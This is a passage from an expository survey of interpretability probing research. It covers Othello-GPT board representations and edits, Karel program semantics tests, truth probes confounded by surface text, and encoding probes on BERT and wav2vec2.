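Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the board or the rules. One version learned from about 110,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, 5.17% after training on championship games and 0.01% after training on random games. Memorising games cannot explain the low error rates, because the rate was still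 only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table shows the error rates in per cent.

| Network | Linear, first layer | Linear, best layer | Non-linear, first layer | Non-linear, best layer |
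|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 24.2 | 23.6 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| Random legal games | 21.9 | 20.4 | 11.3 | 1.7 |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The non-linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7% on the network trained on random games, but barely improved on the linear probe on the untrained network. So the non-linear probe could not recover the board from every set of vectors that preserves the moves.

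*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a remaining doubt. The probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training, read the list of moves from the network's vectors, and compute the board itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this caution about the non-linear probes. The untrained baseline doesn't remove the doubt, because training the network may have made the moves easier to read without making the network compute the board.

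#### New labels for the same board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had performed poorly because of the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player, so a black disc counts as "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. The best linear probe's accuracy on the network trained on random games rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

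The labels matter so much because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of two other facts. For an occupied square, let $m=1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move, and let $b=1$ if that player is Black. The disc is white when $m$ and $b$ differ and black when they are equal. A network can make both bits linearly readable without making the colour linearly readable. A non-linear probe for colour then has to combine the two bits itself, which is a real contribution but much smaller than working out all the flips.

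A linear probe is also far too weak to simulate a game. If the network had stored only who played where and when, the probe would have to compute the flips with a weighted sum. Garg measured how accurately such a record predicts the board by training classifiers on the moves, without simulating any flips. With black and white labels, the classifiers predicted 80% of squares correctly, more than the 74% that a linear probe achieved from the network's vectors. With labels relative to the player, the classifiers reached 81%, while the linear probe reached 99%. The probe therefore achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the classifiers.

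Garg's figures are more useful here than Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline, which makes the effect of training look larger than it is because its accuracy was only 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" would do better, and Li and colleagues' linear probes were about 72% accurate on an untrained network.

#### Editing the board

Both groups also changed the network's vectors to see whether its predicted moves would change to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the vectors by gradient descent until the non-linear probe gave a different state for one square, and repeated this through the remaining layers. They then compared the $N$ moves that were legal on the altered board with the network's top $N$ predictions, and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average was 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it.

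In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, but the average error still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are especially informative because an edit that only replaced one legal game record with another could not have produced them.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the vector at each layer:

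$$x'=x+\alpha\,p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Changing the colour of a disc in this way reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The edit uses the same directions that the probe reads, so it has less freedom than an alignment map that reads along one direction and writes along another.

Nanda and colleagues could also read which discs a move had just flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's moves largely matched the board without that flip, averaging 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit.

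The representation of empty squares is less impressive. A square is empty if no move has named it, so this part of the board is close to a simple record of the input. The "empty" directions pointed almost opposite to what the first attention step adds when a square has been played, and after that step a linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves, but this is too simple for the end of the game. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found correct predictions in layers before the one where the whole board became readable. Edits still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network used the board but probably also had shortcuts that did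 not require all of it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that the board features were similar across models. Because this method doesn't learn from labels, it has less opportunity to learn Othello itself, which makes it a useful addition to the supervised probes.

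### Changing the meaning of a program

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a test for whether the probe computes the property. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The programs could move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up markers. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them, but never the steps in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

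While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard recorded its vectors and trained probes to predict the robot's situation after each instruction: its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies rose closely in step with the share of correct programs during the second half of training.

The model might still have stored only the text, leaving the probe to learn how the robot moves. A control task with random labels could not test this, because no rules would derive random labels from the program. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the instructions meant, reran the same programs, and trained new probes to predict the new situations from the original vectors. They reasoned that if the vectors record only the text, a probe should learn the new meaning as easily as the old one.

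One alternative swapped left and right turns. The other, which they called adversarial, reassigned every instruction:

| Instruction | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
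| move | move | move | turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north with no obstacle ahead, and the program is "turnRight, move". Under the original meaning, the robot turns east and moves one square east. Under the flipped meaning, it ends up one square to the west. Under the adversarial meaning, it moves one square north and then turns west.

The next table gives the combined accuracy in per cent for the robot's current situation.

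| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings. Jin and Rinard conclude that the vectors hold more than a record of the text, and that at least part of the original score reflects what the model represents. But the strongest probe's score fell by only 1.7 and 6.2 points. That probe could predict most of the robot's situations under rules the model had never encountered, so its 82.3% on the original rules is weak evidence of what the model had learned.

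A small drop under the flipped meaning need not count against the model. If no obstacles interfere, the flipped path is the mirror image of the original one, so a probe could read the original situation and reflect it. This explanation does not cover the adversarial meaning, because the two paths have no such simple relation. In that case, the two-layer probe must have relied heavily on information about the program itself.

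The larger drop under the adversarial meaning may have another cause. Under the original rules, the two marker instructions leave the robot's position and direction unchanged. Under the adversarial rules, every instruction either turns the robot or tries to move it, so its situation may be harder to predict from the same record, regardless of what the model represents.

The design also has a confound that affects both alternatives. The model's prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot should end up under the original meaning. If the vectors preserve those grids, a probe can use them to help predict the robot's later situations under the original meaning, but they give the wrong destination under the new meanings. A model that stored only text could therefore produce some drop. The grids would also become a more reliable clue as the model wrote more correct programs, which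 could help explain why the drop grew with the model's ability. Comparing only early steps in long programs would reduce this problem.

Jin and Rinard also argue that the model plans ahead, because probes could predict the robot's situation after instructions the model had not yet written. The evidence is weak. One step ahead, the two-layer probe was less accurate (79.2%) than assuming that the situation would not change (83.9%). Two steps ahead, the probe was slightly better, at 77.3% against 75.6%.

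The Othello result is stronger evidence that the network, rather than the probe, computed the state being read out. A linear probe came close to perfect accuracy, and editing the network's representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. Jin and Rinard's intervention changes only the labels, not the model, so it cannot show whether the model uses the robot's situation to write its programs.

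### A probe can read a correlated property

Even if the probe detects something the network learned, that may not be the property the researcher had in mind. For example, a part-of-speech probe can mainly identify the word rather than its part of speech.

Garg found a clear case in research on truth. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. Some of their data consisted of sentences like "Sixty is larger than forty", which are true exactly when the first number is larger. A classifier that used only the letters and words of the sentence, without any language model, reached 99% accuracy.

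Replacing "larger than" with "smaller than" reverses which order of the numbers makes a sentence true. The text classifier trained on "larger than" was wrong about every "smaller than" sentence. A published probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right about only 7% of them, and one on the 70-billion-parameter model about 55%. The smaller model's probe scored far below 50%, so it had picked up something systematic, but that was closer to "the first number is larger" than to truth.

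Training on both kinds of sentence breaks this correlation. Probes trained this way were 97% accurate on both models when tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the text classifier was at chance. This is much better evidence for a general representation of truth than a high score on new sentences of the kind the probe was trained on.

Some datasets cannot separate the explanations. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's vectors with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's text classifiers reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the probes' success does not show whether the chatbot represents its users.

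### Predicting the vectors from the properties

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address correlated properties by reversing the direction of the probe, as Ivanova and colleagues had recommended for comparing sets of properties. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to reconstruct a network's vectors from several sets of properties at once. They then leave out one set, fit the regression again and see how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If $U$ is the share of the variance in the vectors that the regression fails to explain, the contribution of a set $F$ is

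$$U(\text{all sets except }F)-U(\text{all sets}).$$

If a network's vectors depended only on word identity, and the regression fully captured word identity, then leaving grammatical category out of the regression would make no difference. But a conventional probe could still predict the category well.

The method also puts different properties on a common scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, conventional probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these numbers don't show which matters more to the representation. The encoding probe showed that speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity. After the researchers trained the model further to recognise speakers, speaker identity contributed more in the top layers and speech sounds contributed almost nothing. A conventional probe could still identify the sounds there better than chance.

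Shen and colleagues compared how much fastText word vectors and syntactic properties, such as part of speech, dependency label and depth in the parse tree, helped to reconstruct BERT's representations. Leaving out the syntactic properties made the reconstruction worse at every layer, although leaving out the word vectors had a larger effect. They conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information beyond what the words explain.

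This conclusion needs better controls. The regression can use fastText vectors only linearly, while BERT's own word vectors may depend on the word in other ways. Part of speech could then improve the reconstruction by supplying a non-linear function of the word, much as $O^2$ helped a linear probe that already had $O$. Giving the regression a separate indicator for each word would rule this out, because any function of the word is linear in those indicators.

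The syntactic set also includes the word's position and the sentence's length. BERT adds a position vector to every token before its first layer, so position should help reconstruct BERT's vectors even if they contain no grammatical information. To measure the contribution of grammar, the regression would have to keep position and length when it leaves out the grammatical labels.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational, that linear regression can miss non-linear relations, and that the contribution of a set of properties depends on how many it contains and how detailed they are. A large contribution also does not show that the model uses a property. It measures how much of the vectors' variation the property accounts for, and a later layer may depend on a direction along which the vectors hardly vary.
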